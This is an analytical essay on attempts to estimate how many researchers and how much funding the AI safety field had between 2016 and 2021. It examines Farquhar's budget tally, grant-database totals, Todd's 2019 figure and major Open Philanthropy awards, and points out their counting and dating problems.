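# Estimates of the size and spending of the AI safety field, 2016 to 2021

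## What was being counted, and why anyone wanted the number

The AI safety field consists of the people and organisations who say they are working to reduce catastrophic or existential risk from advanced AI. An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or a permanent loss on a similar scale. Some of them do technical research on how to make AI systems behave as intended, and others do governance research on the policies and institutions that advanced AI might require. Between 2016 and 2021, a few people tried to estimate how many researchers did this full time and how much money funded their work. They had no official statistics, so they used budgets, grant records and staff lists, and guessed at the rest.

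Public alarm about AI risk ran high in 2014 and 2015, was lower from 2016 to 2021, and returned much more strongly after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. If the field grew during the quieter years, its capacity did not depend on news coverage, but if it stayed the same size or shrank, perhaps it did. Estimates from those years are the main evidence either way.

### The field at the start

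The AI safety field was very small. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), an overview by the charity evaluator GiveWell, listed five organisations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit doing mathematical work on how to make smarter-than-human AI beneficial, took in $1,237,557 in 2014. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had a budget of about $1 million in 2013, which also covered risks other than AI. GiveWell had no figures for the other three, which were new: the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford, and the Future of Life Institute in Boston, which relied on volunteers.

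The volunteers had just become the field's most important funders. After they held a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, the entrepreneur Elon Musk promised the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) reports that the institute set aside about $6 million for a first competition and received more good proposals than that could cover. Open Philanthropy, a funder that then shared staff with GiveWell and has since become Coefficient Giving, added $1,186,000. In *And the winners are…*, Tegmark (2015) announced for the institute that 37 teams would share about $7 million over three years. Almost 300 had applied, and by GiveWell's account they had requested nearly $100 million in total. Academics apply for most funding on offer, but the figure does suggest that funds were scarcer than willing researchers.

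Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had helped set up the Cambridge centre in 2012, also gave money, as did some smaller donors. Companies were harder to classify. Holden Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* set out Open Philanthropy's view of the field in 2016. He noted that Musk had turned his time and much of his money to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and that other private labs had expressed "informal interest". He knew of no other private funder of similar size. Open Philanthropy became the largest funder of the trough years.

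### Public attention from 2014 to 2023

*Diary of a Doomer*, a first-hand account of twelve years spent arguing about AI risk, traces the first burst of alarm to an article that the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published in the spring of 2014. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out a few months later, and in October Elon Musk said that with AI "we are summoning the demon". By July 2015, Fortune (2015) was introducing the Future of Life Institute's grants to business readers by describing the fears that Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates shared about AI.

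The decline that followed is harder to document, because the repeated polls either start too late or skip the years in between. The best series is British. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial intelligence…* (2023) compares answers to a question that lets people pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. In 2016, 5 per cent picked robots or AI. The figure was 7 per cent in February 2022 and had reached 17 per cent by the middle of 2023. This is good evidence that concern was low and then suddenly returned, but it cannot show a fall because the series begins after the burst was over.

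American polls make the trough less certain. In 2015, Monmouth University asked Americans how worried they were that intelligent machines might one day threaten humanity's existence, and 55 per cent were not too worried or not worried at all. Monmouth University (2023) repeated the question and found the proportions reversed, with worry up from 44 to 55 per cent, but it had not asked it in between. The only American figure from the middle of the trough comes from a partisan blog. Hot Air's *Poll* (2019) reports a Scott Rasmussen survey in which 57 per cent of voters called AI at least somewhat of a threat to the human race, which, taken at face value, would mean there was no trough.

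The wording probably explains much of the conflict. Respondents asked only about AI can agree that it is a threat even if they rarely think about it. YouGov's respondents could choose only three threats from a list that also included nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, so their answers reflect what was already on their minds. Few chose AI before 2023. Even so, support for government contingency plans against AI appears, from YouGov's figures, to have risen from about 27 per cent in 2016 to 44 per cent in 2022, so latent concern seems to have grown while AI stayed near the bottom of the list.

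Newspaper coverage does not show a simple fall either. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched a news database for articles that mentioned both terms and found that interest picked up from around 2017. In the British press, she found prominent warnings in 2014 and 2015, scattered items in the following years (an open letter on autonomous weapons, a report on malicious uses, a book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord), and a surge in 2023. A raw count like this can rise because journalists are writing more about AI in general, even if the share of articles that dwell on catastrophe is shrinking. CSET's *Contending Frames*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, reports a similar pattern in three news outlets between 2012 and 2019. The number of articles describing AI as a race between rivals grew, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015.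 Coverage of extinction may have followed a different path.

The first burst was also small compared with the second. The Conversation's *How apocalypse became a secular as well as religious idea* found that AI was practically absent from newspaper articles about the apocalypse through 2015. 2023 was the first year in which more of these articles mentioned AI than nuclear weapons. On balance, there is strong evidence that prominence was low between 2016 and early 2022 and then rose steeply again. The drop from a peak in 2015 is inferred and less certain.

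General coverage of AI certainly had no trough. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, review earlier studies, most of which found a steep increase beginning around 2014 to 2016, though one study of English-language quality newspapers found a decline after 2018. In their own sample of 18 popular news sites, coverage rose tenfold in the six months after ChatGPT's release, from levels that were already historically high. AI also came up more often among politicians and executives. The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* counted more than ten times as much AI-related activity in the US Congress of 2017 and 2018 as in earlier Congresses, and the share of American companies' earnings calls that mentioned AI rose from 0.01 per cent in 2010 to 0.42 per cent in 2018.

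Most discussion under that heading was about subjects other than AI safety. According to the AI Index, 17.7 per cent of the world's AI news over two and a half years also mentioned jobs, while 0.99 per cent mentioned killer robots or autonomous weapons. The same gap persisted after the return. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that in Sweden, articles about short-term risks multiplied from January 2023, while articles about long-term risks rose more modestly. So during the trough years, the AI safety field existed alongside a booming subject whose audience was mostly interested in other things. That matters for the estimates because a field can grow when a neighbouring one booms, for instance by hiring from a growing supply of machine learning graduates, even if nobody pays attention to its own concerns.

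### Why a small number was useful

The estimators wanted to know how neglected AI safety was, meaning how few resources it already received. Effective altruists, who try to work out where a donation or a career will do the most good, rank problems by neglectedness, importance and tractability. They expect diminishing returns as a field grows, because the first researchers take the most promising questions and later ones get what is left.

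A common simplification is to assume that every doubling of a field's resources produces the same amount of progress. Progress then rises with the logarithm of total resources *R*, and the value of one more dollar is proportional to 1/*R*. A gift of $100,000 adds 2 per cent to a field that spends $5 million a year and 0.2 per cent to one that spends $50 million, so it does about ten times as much good in the smaller field. An estimate that misses half of the spending therefore makes the next dollar look twice as valuable as it is.

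*How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used the figure this way. It told readers that the problem was mostly neglected, with funding "well under $10 million a year", and pointed them to a guide to working on it. A known weakness of this inference is that a field may be small because it contains little useful work. A field with hardly any experienced people may also be unable to train newcomers, in which case the doubling rule fails at the sizes in question here.

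Karnofsky took the first of these worries seriously. His 2016 post explained why Open Philanthropy would make AI risk a major priority, although tractability had long been his biggest reservation. On importance, he saw at least a 10 per cent chance that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years. He defined this as AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Such systems might be misused, or might pursue badly specified goals with catastrophic results. On neglectedness, he saw a few organisations working on the problem, most of them tied to effective altruism, with little overlap between their staff and experienced machine learning researchers. He became more optimistic about tractability partly through a series of conversations about concrete technical problems, such as how to ensure that a system trained with rewards does not tamper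 with the reward signal. He also gave a reason to fund the field that did not depend on any particular problem being solvable yet. One of the things philanthropy does best, he wrote, is to give "steady, long-term support as fields and institutions grow". He argued that even if the early research came to nothing, more people would have thought about the risks.

Karnofsky did not want the field to get much more attention. He thought publicity had already produced crude portrayals of the risk, which might provoke premature regulation and make AI researchers hostile. He saw few grants that were ready to make, expected to spend senior staff time first, and warned that large sums could be a long way off. Any effect of his decision on the spending figures should therefore appear with a lag.

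He also acknowledged that the well-funded AI labs might end up doing all the relevant work, which would make the philanthropy unnecessary, and that his circle might be an "echo chamber" in which close advisers and the effective altruism community reinforced each other's views.

That second doubt applies to the estimates too. Most of the people who made them worked for, or were close to, organisations that recruited for the field or funded it. In its write-up of the 2015 grant, GiveWell disclosed that one of its analysts had previously run MIRI, and that MIRI's director at the time shared a house with two other GiveWell analysts. Such ties gave estimators access to budgets and staff numbers that an outsider would have struggled to get. They also gave estimators an interest in a low total and left them knowing little about people outside their own network. Bias is most likely in their decisions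 about whom to leave out, and there is no need to suspect that they invented figures.

### What counts as a dollar, a person and a field

An *award* is money promised in a grant, and *spending* is money that pays for work in a given year. Good Ventures financed Open Philanthropy's contribution to the 2015 competition, and its *Future of Life Institute* (2015) lists that contribution as $1,186,000 under August 2015. The research it helped to pay for ran for up to three years, and Musk's $6 million came with a condition that the institute pay it out at $2 million a year. A count by date of award therefore shows about $7.2 million from the competition in 2015 and nothing in 2016 or 2017, which looks like a collapse in funding, while a count by date of spending shows steady support of a little over $2 million a year.

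Headcounts can mislead in a similar way. A *full-time equivalent* (FTE) is one person's full working time, so two half-time researchers make one FTE. Katja Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, reported that AI Impacts, her project on the future of AI, had won $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute and $49,310 from the Future of Life Institute, enough for one part-time researcher until September 2016. That researcher adds one to a count of people but only half to a count of FTEs, if part-time meant half-time. The second grant could also be counted twice in a total of the field's money, once as income of the Future of Life Institute and again in the budget of AI Impacts.

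The 2015 winners also illustrate the difference between technical research, such as a MIRI project on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values, and governance research, such as a new Oxford and Cambridge centre for AI policy. Many estimates cover only technical researchers, so comparing one of them with a later figure for the whole field would show growth even if the field had not grown.

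The field's outer boundary causes the most trouble. *Self-described* work is work that researchers say is meant to reduce catastrophic risk, and *adjacent* work might reduce the risk although the researchers have other aims. One of the 37 winners was a Carnegie Mellon project on making AI systems explain their decisions, which a researcher could pursue without any concern about extinction. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) observes that people often define the field as only or mainly about catastrophic harms, and argues against any sharp line between those and lesser ones. If that is right, totals based on self-description are too low, though they can be checked by asking researchers about their aims. Such totals can also grow faster than the work itself, because when the label becomes respectable, researchers already doing adjacent work may adopt it without changing what they do.

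### What growth, steadiness and mere survival would look like

If the field grew, FTE should rise over several years by more than the margin of error, in counts that use the same method and boundary. If counts gave 50 FTE in 2016 and 60 in 2018, and either could be wrong by a third, the increase would not show that the field grew. A rise from 50 to 150 would be hard to attribute to error. Spending should rise too, but it is weaker evidence on its own, because a field that doubles its salaries without hiring anyone gains little capacity.

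If the field *held steady*, FTE and inflation-adjusted spending should fluctuate around a constant level, with new arrivals roughly replacing the people who leave. Awards could still vary sharply from year to year, as they did in 2015.

*Mere survival* would mean that the best-known organisations stayed open while their staff shrank, smaller groups around them closed, or everyone came to depend on one funder's renewals. Estimators can't easily notice this, because a list of organisations drawn up in 2022 starts with those that exist in 2022, which introduces survivorship bias. Tracing the list backwards, known as back-calculation, picks up young organisations that were small or absent in 2016 but misses those that had staff then and later closed. The estimates can therefore show growth even if the field only replaced its losses.

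## Spending from 2014 to 2017, added up from organisations' budgets

In February 2017 Sebastian Farquhar, of the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford, tried to add up everything the AI safety field had spent. His article, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), put the total at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and forecast $10.5 million for 2017. On these figures, the field's spending doubled in 2016, the first of the trough years. But most of the increase came from grants that the Future of Life Institute had made in 2015, at the height of the alarm, so the doubling is not good evidence that the field could grow without public attention.

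### What went into the total

Farquhar counted organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence. He included projects that described themselves this way or that people in the field pointed out to him. He left out near-term policy work, and research done for other reasons on topics such as verification and transparency. Where an organisation worked only partly on AI safety, he estimated the share from its projects. He estimated the Future of Humanity Institute's spending at $0.8 million for 2014, based on a conversation. GiveWell had put the institute's whole budget at about $1 million the year before, so he seems to have treated roughly four-fifths of its work as AI safety.

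| $ million | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research, universities | 0 | 0 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Technical research, companies | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical research, non-profits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| Strategy (governance research) | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics and outreach | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 1.26 |
| Rationality training | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | left open |
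| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 9.09 |

Farquhar applied his definition loosely. His list contains 34 of the 37 projects that the Future of Life Institute funded in 2015. The three he left out dealt with legal liability, autonomous weapons and the future of work, which fits his exclusion of near-term policy. But he included a Stanford study of the transition to an AI economy and a Michigan project on AI threats to the financial system, and it is hard to see what rule would include these but exclude the project on the future of work.

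Some of the work may also not have been new. When Open Philanthropy reviewed the 2015 grants after a year and a half, it had become somewhat more worried about proposals that addressed AI safety in name while the researchers carried on with what they would have done anyway. Farquhar's total includes any such projects, even though they didn't add to the field's capacity. Open Philanthropy did not say how many of the 37 projects this concern applied to.

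The list also leaves out some spending. It has no line for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which Farquhar calls the main long-standing strategy centre after Oxford's, is listed at zero until 2016, when its Future of Life Institute grant begins. The Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills and had long offered them to AI safety researchers, is also listed at zero for 2015, although it spent $920,000 that year. Because the list counts some organisations only once they win a grant, its early totals are too low and the growth from them is too steep.

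The estimate also has some minor errors. Farquhar writes of more than 50 organisations, but his list has 45 lines and about 33 organisations. He tried to avoid counting regranted money twice but warned that he might have failed. He probably did count some twice, because MIRI's Future of Life Institute grant has its own line of $90,000 on top of MIRI's full budget. The published table also swaps the labels for ethics and outreach, so the 2017 increase from $0.17 million to $1.10 million that it shows for outreach was actually in ethics. Almost all of that increase came from two new university centres, at Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon. The estimate probably also includes a little of its own cost, since the Future of Life Institute paid for the project that produced it.

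### Dating the money

Farquhar tried to count money spent rather than money awarded. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million, its biggest grant in the field up to then, to help launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, as *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* reported. Counting that award in full would have nearly doubled Farquhar's total for the year. Instead he entered $0.05 million for 2016 and $0.5 million for 2017, because the centre still had to hire people.

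He had no accounts from the individual projects that the Future of Life Institute funded, so he applied one spending schedule to all of its grants: nothing in 2015, 37 per cent in 2016, 31 per cent in 2017 and 32 per cent later. He took the percentages from aggregate data and shifted them slightly later, since money can take months to pass through a university's bureaucracy. Under this schedule, a $180,000 grant to the Yale ethicist Wendell Wallach counts as about $67,000 of spending in 2016, $56,000 in 2017 and $58,000 afterwards.

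Farquhar admitted that the schedule would be wrong for individual grants, and the grant to AI Impacts is a clear example. Grace expected it to pay for the year after September 2015. If it was spent evenly over that year, about a third was spent in 2015 and the rest in 2016, but the schedule puts nearly two-thirds of it in 2017 or later.

The largest grant did not follow the schedule. According to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, Nick Bostrom's new strategy centre at Oxford was to receive $1.5 million. Farquhar's list gives it $0.13 million in 2015 and $0.5 million in each of the next two years. These figures match an even spread of the money over three years from the autumn of 2015. That is sensible, but it contradicts his statement that he assumed all grantees spent nothing in 2015.

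If Farquhar had treated the smaller grants the same way, his estimates would show the field growing by two-thirds in 2016 instead of doubling. His figures imply that these grants totalled about $4.9 million, and the institute expected most projects to start by September 2015. Spreading the money evenly over three years from then adds about $0.5 million to 2015 and removes about $0.2 million from 2016, which makes the totals $3.8 million and $6.4 million. The estimated growth therefore depends on when a few dozen research groups are assumed to have spent their money. Farquhar's delay may still be more accurate for universities, where a professor often has to find a student before spending anything.

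### Pricing company researchers

Companies did not publish safety budgets, so Farquhar talked to some of their researchers, and to people outside the companies, about how much time each person spent on AI safety. He then multiplied the number of full-time equivalents by $300,000, which was meant to cover salary, overheads and computing. He called this a very loose approximation.

His figure of $1.6 million for companies in 2016 therefore represents a little over five people. He thought Google DeepMind had three or four full-time equivalents working on safety at the end of that year, and OpenAI and Google Brain, another AI research group at Google, each had between 0.5 and 1.5. MIRI was still the largest technical group, with seven research fellows and a budget of $1.75 million.

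Even if Farquhar's staff numbers are right, he puts some of the spending in the wrong year. He counts $1 million of DeepMind spending in 2016, enough to employ more than three people for the full year, but most of its safety researchers joined at the very end of 2016. If the team averaged one and a half people over the year, it cost nearer $0.45 million, and about $0.55 million of the growth belongs in 2017. He also counts half a researcher at OpenAI for all of 2015, although OpenAI wasn't founded until that December.

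The 2016 total also depends on the assumed cost of a company researcher. It rises to about $8.2 million if that cost is $600,000 and falls to about $5.8 million if it is $150,000.

A more serious problem arises when people change jobs. If a researcher who costs a non-profit $60,000 a year moves to DeepMind at a cost of $300,000, and the non-profit leaves the post empty, the field's measured spending rises by $240,000 a year although the number of researchers has not changed. The $60,000 figure is plausible, as Open Philanthropy found that many of the 2015 projects had budgets averaging around that much a year, less than it would have expected a single graduate student to cost.

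Farquhar acknowledged that several key researchers had moved from MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute to DeepMind and OpenAI, and that such a move could multiply a lightly funded researcher's measured cost by about ten. He added that a researcher might conceivably be ten times more valuable at DeepMind, in which case the higher figure would not be misleading about the field's influence. It would still be a misleading basis for estimating how many people worked in the field.

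Company researchers do not look far more expensive when compared with the average cost of a non-profit one. MIRI's whole budget, which also pays for other staff, rent and events, comes to $250,000 for each of its seven fellows. The distortion comes from researchers who move from a non-profit to a company, because each departure removes only a salary from the non-profit's budget but adds a salary, overheads and computing to the company's.

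### Where the growth of 2016 came from

Spending rose by $3.28 million in 2016. The smaller Future of Life Institute grants account for about $1.8 million of this, Bostrom's centre for $0.37 million, and company researchers for $0.9 million. Everyone else together added about $0.2 million.

MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute made up the entire total in 2014. Excluding money that came through the Future of Life Institute, their combined budgets were $2.45 million in both 2015 and 2016. Most of their growth came in 2015, when MIRI's spending rose from $0.95 million to $1.65 million.

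About two-thirds of the growth in the first trough year was money that funders had committed in 2015. The growth was still real, since the grants paid for projects and some of the people on them were new to the field. But a doubling that followed from a single burst of giving is weak evidence of what the field could do once the burst was over. Judging that requires looking at 2017 and 2018.

### Technical and strategy work

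Farquhar writes that strategy budgets grew by about 20 per cent in 2016, but the article's table shows a rise of 61 per cent, from $0.93 million to $1.50 million. The 20 per cent figure is closer to the previous year's rise of 16 per cent and may be a mistake.

Farquhar's broader point, that strategy work had not kept up with technical research, still holds, though less strongly. Technical spending rose by 98 per cent in 2016, and strategy's share of the total fell from 46 per cent in 2014 to 23 per cent in 2016. He suspected that the route into strategy work was harder to define and improve than the route into technical work, and suggested a master's or doctoral course. The Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research* told a wider audience that strategy, outreach and policy had not kept up. Yet Farquhar, writing in 2017, forecast that strategy spending would grow by 43 per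 cent that year and technical spending by 21 per cent, so he expected the gap to start closing.

### Why later writers say $9 million

Farquhar published two totals for 2017, $9.09 million in a table and $10.5 million in pie charts. The table's total leaves out rationality training, which is marked "tbd". For the charts only, he assumed that the Center for Applied Rationality would spend $1 million, because its figures were not yet available.

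That accounts for about $1 million of the $1.4 million gap. The remaining $0.4 million has no stated source. Farquhar revised the article within a week of publication, and the charts and the table may come from different versions of his data.

The lower figure compares better with 2016. His 2016 figure included only $0.04 million for the Center for Applied Rationality, the part of its work that the Future of Life Institute paid for. Including its whole budget in 2017 changes what is counted and raises the estimate of the field's growth from 39 per cent to 60 per cent.

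The lower figure is also the one that others repeated. Robert Wiblin wrote in a profile of the problem for 80,000 Hours that global spending would be "only $9 million in 2017", up from $3 million in 2015. Both numbers match Farquhar's table, rounded down. The profile's summary, which scores the problem for neglectedness, gives $10 million a year. In *Time to spend more than 0.00001% of world GDP on human-level AI*, Andrew Critch, whom Farquhar thanks for his help, complained about how little the world was spending. He also put the total at about $9 million a year, made up of $5 million for 24 technical projects and $4 million for 20 others. He says that he tallied this from Farquhar's database, and that Farquhar's definition of alignment research was much more liberal than his own.

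All three sources used the same spreadsheet, so their agreement does not confirm the figure. The figure was also a forecast, which Farquhar called "a very loose guess". More than half of the forecast growth came from three new university centres, at Berkeley, Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon. He assumed that each would spend about half a million dollars, but had not interviewed them about how fast they could hire.

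In April 2016, 80,000 Hours said that funding was well under $10 million a year, without showing how it reached that figure. This gives a little independent support to Farquhar's totals for 2015 and 2016, which both fit, but so would almost any other total well below $10 million. That imprecision matters for how 80,000 Hours used the figure, because under the doubling rule a dollar does nearly three times as much good in a field of $3.3 million as in one of $9 million. A reader who compared the old ceiling with the new forecast might also conclude that funding had hardly changed, when on Farquhar's figures it had nearly tripled since 2015.

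### The funding cliff of 2018

Farquhar warned of a "funding cliff" because the academic grants that supported the Future of Life Institute's grantees and the Future of Humanity Institute would end in 2018, and nobody had promised to replace them. The possible remedies he mentioned were a second round of grants from the Future of Life Institute and a new $27 million initiative involving the MIT Media Lab. Critch welcomed the initiative but said it was not alignment research.

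The second round was much smaller. Conn (2018), in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*, lists ten grants worth $2 million in total, again from Musk's original pledge. The projects could run for up to three years from September 2018, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition*. If they all ran for the full term, the grants averaged about $0.7 million a year, compared with the roughly $2 million that the first round provided in 2017. The institute received applications from 181 teams requesting $47 million, according to its *2018 Annual Report* (2019), so the grants covered about 4 per cent of the amount requested, down from about 7 per cent in 2015.

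With only the Future of Life Institute's funding, the field would therefore have lost about $1.3 million a year, but Open Philanthropy made up the difference before the loss occurred. Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017) records a July 2017 award of $2.4 million over four years to Yoshua Bengio's institute in Montreal. Farquhar had expected a grant like this but left it out of his forecast. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) records another $3.75 million over three years for MIRI, replacing an earlier grant of $500,000. If that earlier grant covered one year, the two awards together added about $1.35 million a year, almost exactly the amount at risk. The Berkeley centre also received its $5.5 million, and OpenAI received a much larger grant of $30 million.

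MIRI (2018) announced that 341 people and organisations had given $2.5 million to its 2017 fundraiser. Several of the largest gifts came from people who had invested in cryptocurrency. Farquhar had forecast that MIRI's total budget for 2017 would be $2 million. *Timeline of AI safety* describes funding in 2018 as steadier than before, with more regular grants from the Long-Term Future Fund (a pool of effective altruists' donations) and a new annual fellowship from Open Philanthropy.

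The field as a whole did not see the expected sharp drop in funding, but many of the original grantees may have. Of the ten lead researchers in the second round, only Stefano Ermon at Stanford and Owain Evans at Oxford had also led projects in the first. Most of the other first-round leads were professors with other sources of money, and grant lists don't show whether they kept working on AI safety or returned to their pre-2015 work.

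The money that replaced the 37 grants of 2015 was also more concentrated. The *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* (2018) described Nick Beckstead, who worked at Open Philanthropy and also managed the Long-Term Future Fund, as probably the most important funder of the work.

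## Spending from 2017 to 2021, added up from grants

Most estimates for the years after 2017 come from grant records. In the best known estimate, the field received about $40 million in 2019, more than four times the $9 million that Farquhar had forecast for 2017. But about $28 million of the 2019 total comes from two Open Philanthropy awards, one to OpenAI and one to a new think tank at Georgetown University. The estimated growth therefore depends on whether those awards paid for AI safety work and which years they are counted in.

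### How to build a total from grants

Open Philanthropy publishes a database with the recipient, amount, month and focus area of each grant. To estimate spending, researchers pick out the grants on AI risk, add them up by year, do the same for other funders, and subtract any money that one funder passed to another. They have to guess how much came from donors who don't publish their grants.

The downloadable version of Open Philanthropy's grants database has misled people about its AI spending because it labels few of the grants as AI. Grilo (2022), in *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, found only three grants under the AI heading in the download, compared with 107 on the website. Tyler Maule (2022), in *Historical EA funding data*, gives the likely reason. Open Philanthropy had placed AI risk inside a broader category, longtermism (work for the benefit of the far future), and the download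 kept only one label for each grant. A grant of more than $13 million from March 2022 lost its AI label this way. One reader of Maule's data relied on the download and concluded that Open Philanthropy had given AI work only $1.8 million in early 2022, about a tenth of what the FTX Future Fund had given.

Some grant amounts are not final. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* lists about $1 million for four doctoral students over five years, an amount that may change with tuition fees and exchange rates.

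### Todd's $40 million for 2019

The $40 million figure comes from 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021). Benjamin Todd, a co-founder, calculated it in early 2020 as part of his estimate that effective altruists gave away a total of $416 million a year. AI risk received about as much as biosecurity and less than a quarter as much as global health.

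Open Philanthropy often pays for three or more years at once, so Todd averaged its grants from 2017 to 2019 instead of using 2019 alone. He guessed that other donors gave $30 million a year to long-term causes and to building effective altruism. He reached that figure by tallying the medium-sized donors he knew about and rounding up, then divided it among causes based on his impressions.

Todd did not say how much of the $30 million he assigned to AI, but it can't have been much more than $10 million. Between 2017 and 2019, Open Philanthropy alone promised at least $91 million for AI risk, or about $30 million a year. That total consists of $30 million to OpenAI, $55 million to Georgetown, and the MIRI and Montreal awards that helped offset the funding cliff Farquhar described.

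Todd's three-year average suits three-year grants, but the Georgetown award was meant to last five years, from 2019 to 2023, at $11 million a year. Dividing the whole award by three counts it as $18 million a year. Spreading the Georgetown and OpenAI awards over their actual terms lowers their combined contribution to 2019 from $28 million to $21 million, and Todd's total to about $33 million. Without the OpenAI award, that total is $23 million, and without either award it is about $12 million.

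The last of these compares best with Farquhar's forecast, which predates the Georgetown centre. Farquhar also included about $2 million for researchers at companies, whom Todd's method mostly misses. Subtracting that $2 million leaves $7 million for 2017. On that basis, funding grew by about two-thirds in two years, which is fast but far less than a quadrupling.

The same article also gives a combined figure of $83 million for AI, not all of which is funding. It includes $43 million for the labour of about 430 highly engaged effective altruists, valued at a guessed $100,000 a year each. Grants pay some of their salaries, so the total may count part of their work twice.

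In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put that year's spending on AI risk at between $10 million and $50 million. 80,000 Hours later used a figure of about $50 million for the same year. Ord's range is probably right, but it is too wide to show a trend. Compared with $9 million in 2017, it could mean anything from almost no growth to a fivefold increase.

### Booking awards at once or spreading them out

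Open Philanthropy's pages confirm the size of both big awards. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million for OpenAI in March 2017, at $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records $55 million over five years, awarded in January 2019 to launch the centre (CSET).

Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* lists another $38.92 million for Georgetown over three years, which is more than OpenAI's award. With a further $8 million in January 2021, Georgetown's awards came to almost $102 million. CSET has carried a report that puts the August gift at $42 million and total funding at over $100 million, which roughly matches these figures.

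The table shows how spreading awards over several years changes the yearly figures. The first two rows cover only OpenAI's award and Georgetown's first award. The other two rows add seven more: Georgetown's two awards of 2021, the 2017 awards to MIRI and Montreal, the 2021 fellowships, and two awards to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, of $5.5 million in 2016 and about $11 million in 2021.

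| Open Philanthropy awards, $ million | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and first Georgetown award, booked at once | 0 | 30.0 | 0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same two, spread over their terms | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 21.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| All nine awards, booked at once | 5.5 | 36.2 | 0 | 55.0 | 0 | 58.9 |
| All nine awards, spread over their terms | 1.1 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 24.0 | 12.7 | 34.4 |

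The spread figures are based on assumed equal yearly instalments, starting in the year of the award. Berkeley's first award is spread over an assumed five years, until its renewal, and Georgetown's $8 million is counted entirely in 2021. In the years shown as zero, Open Philanthropy still made many smaller grants, and in 2019 it renewed its support for MIRI and for Ought, a research non-profit.

If each of the nine awards is counted in full in the year it was made, funding appears to collapse in 2018, recover, and collapse again in 2020. Spreading the awards over the years they covered shows steady support in 2017 and 2018, and a drop in 2020 when the OpenAI money ended. The 2021 figure is on the high side because it includes a full year of an award made in August. Counting only five months of that award lowers the figure to about $27 million. About $58 million of the $156 million in these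 awards was for work after 2021, so treating awards as spending puts over a third of the money in years before it was used.

The year of an award can also be ambiguous. The database dates Georgetown's first award, of $55 million, to January 2019, but Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* calls it the largest AI recommendation of 2018. His *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* calls it the largest of 2019, but notes that the previous review had already covered it. An estimator who worked from the annual reviews would therefore count the award in 2018, which would change that year's total from the lowest in the table to the highest up to that point. Someone who combined the reviews with the database could easily count the award twice.

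### Whether the two awards paid for AI safety work

The OpenAI grant was for general support, and Open Philanthropy wrote at the time that most of OpenAI's work was advancing the state of the art in AI. Open Philanthropy expected the main benefit to come from a partnership in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board, visit about once a week, and oversee its safety and governance work jointly with another board member. OpenAI had originally asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing this larger grant.

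Open Philanthropy's $30 million award to OpenAI mainly bought influence over a company-sized research effort. That influence may have been worth far more than $30 million of ordinary grants if OpenAI turned out to matter as much as Open Philanthropy thought it might, but the award is a poor measure of how much AI safety research took place. Farquhar's estimates imply that OpenAI's safety researchers cost at most $450,000 a year at the end of 2016, less than 5 per cent of a $10 million instalment. Although the safety team grew afterwards, a spending estimate should include the team's costs and leave out the award. Including both would count some work twice.

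It is also unclear how much difference the grant made. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a forum discussion, one participant who had discussed it with Karnofsky thought that without the grant OpenAI would certainly still have existed, and would probably have raised its next round sooner or received more from its original funders. If so, the grant added little to OpenAI's resources in the long run. Another participant wondered whether, without it, OpenAI would have achieved enough to attract a billion dollars from Microsoft before its money ran out. Open Philanthropy also had close ties to OpenAI. Two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties, but they give outsiders reason to be careful about accepting its classification of the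 grant.

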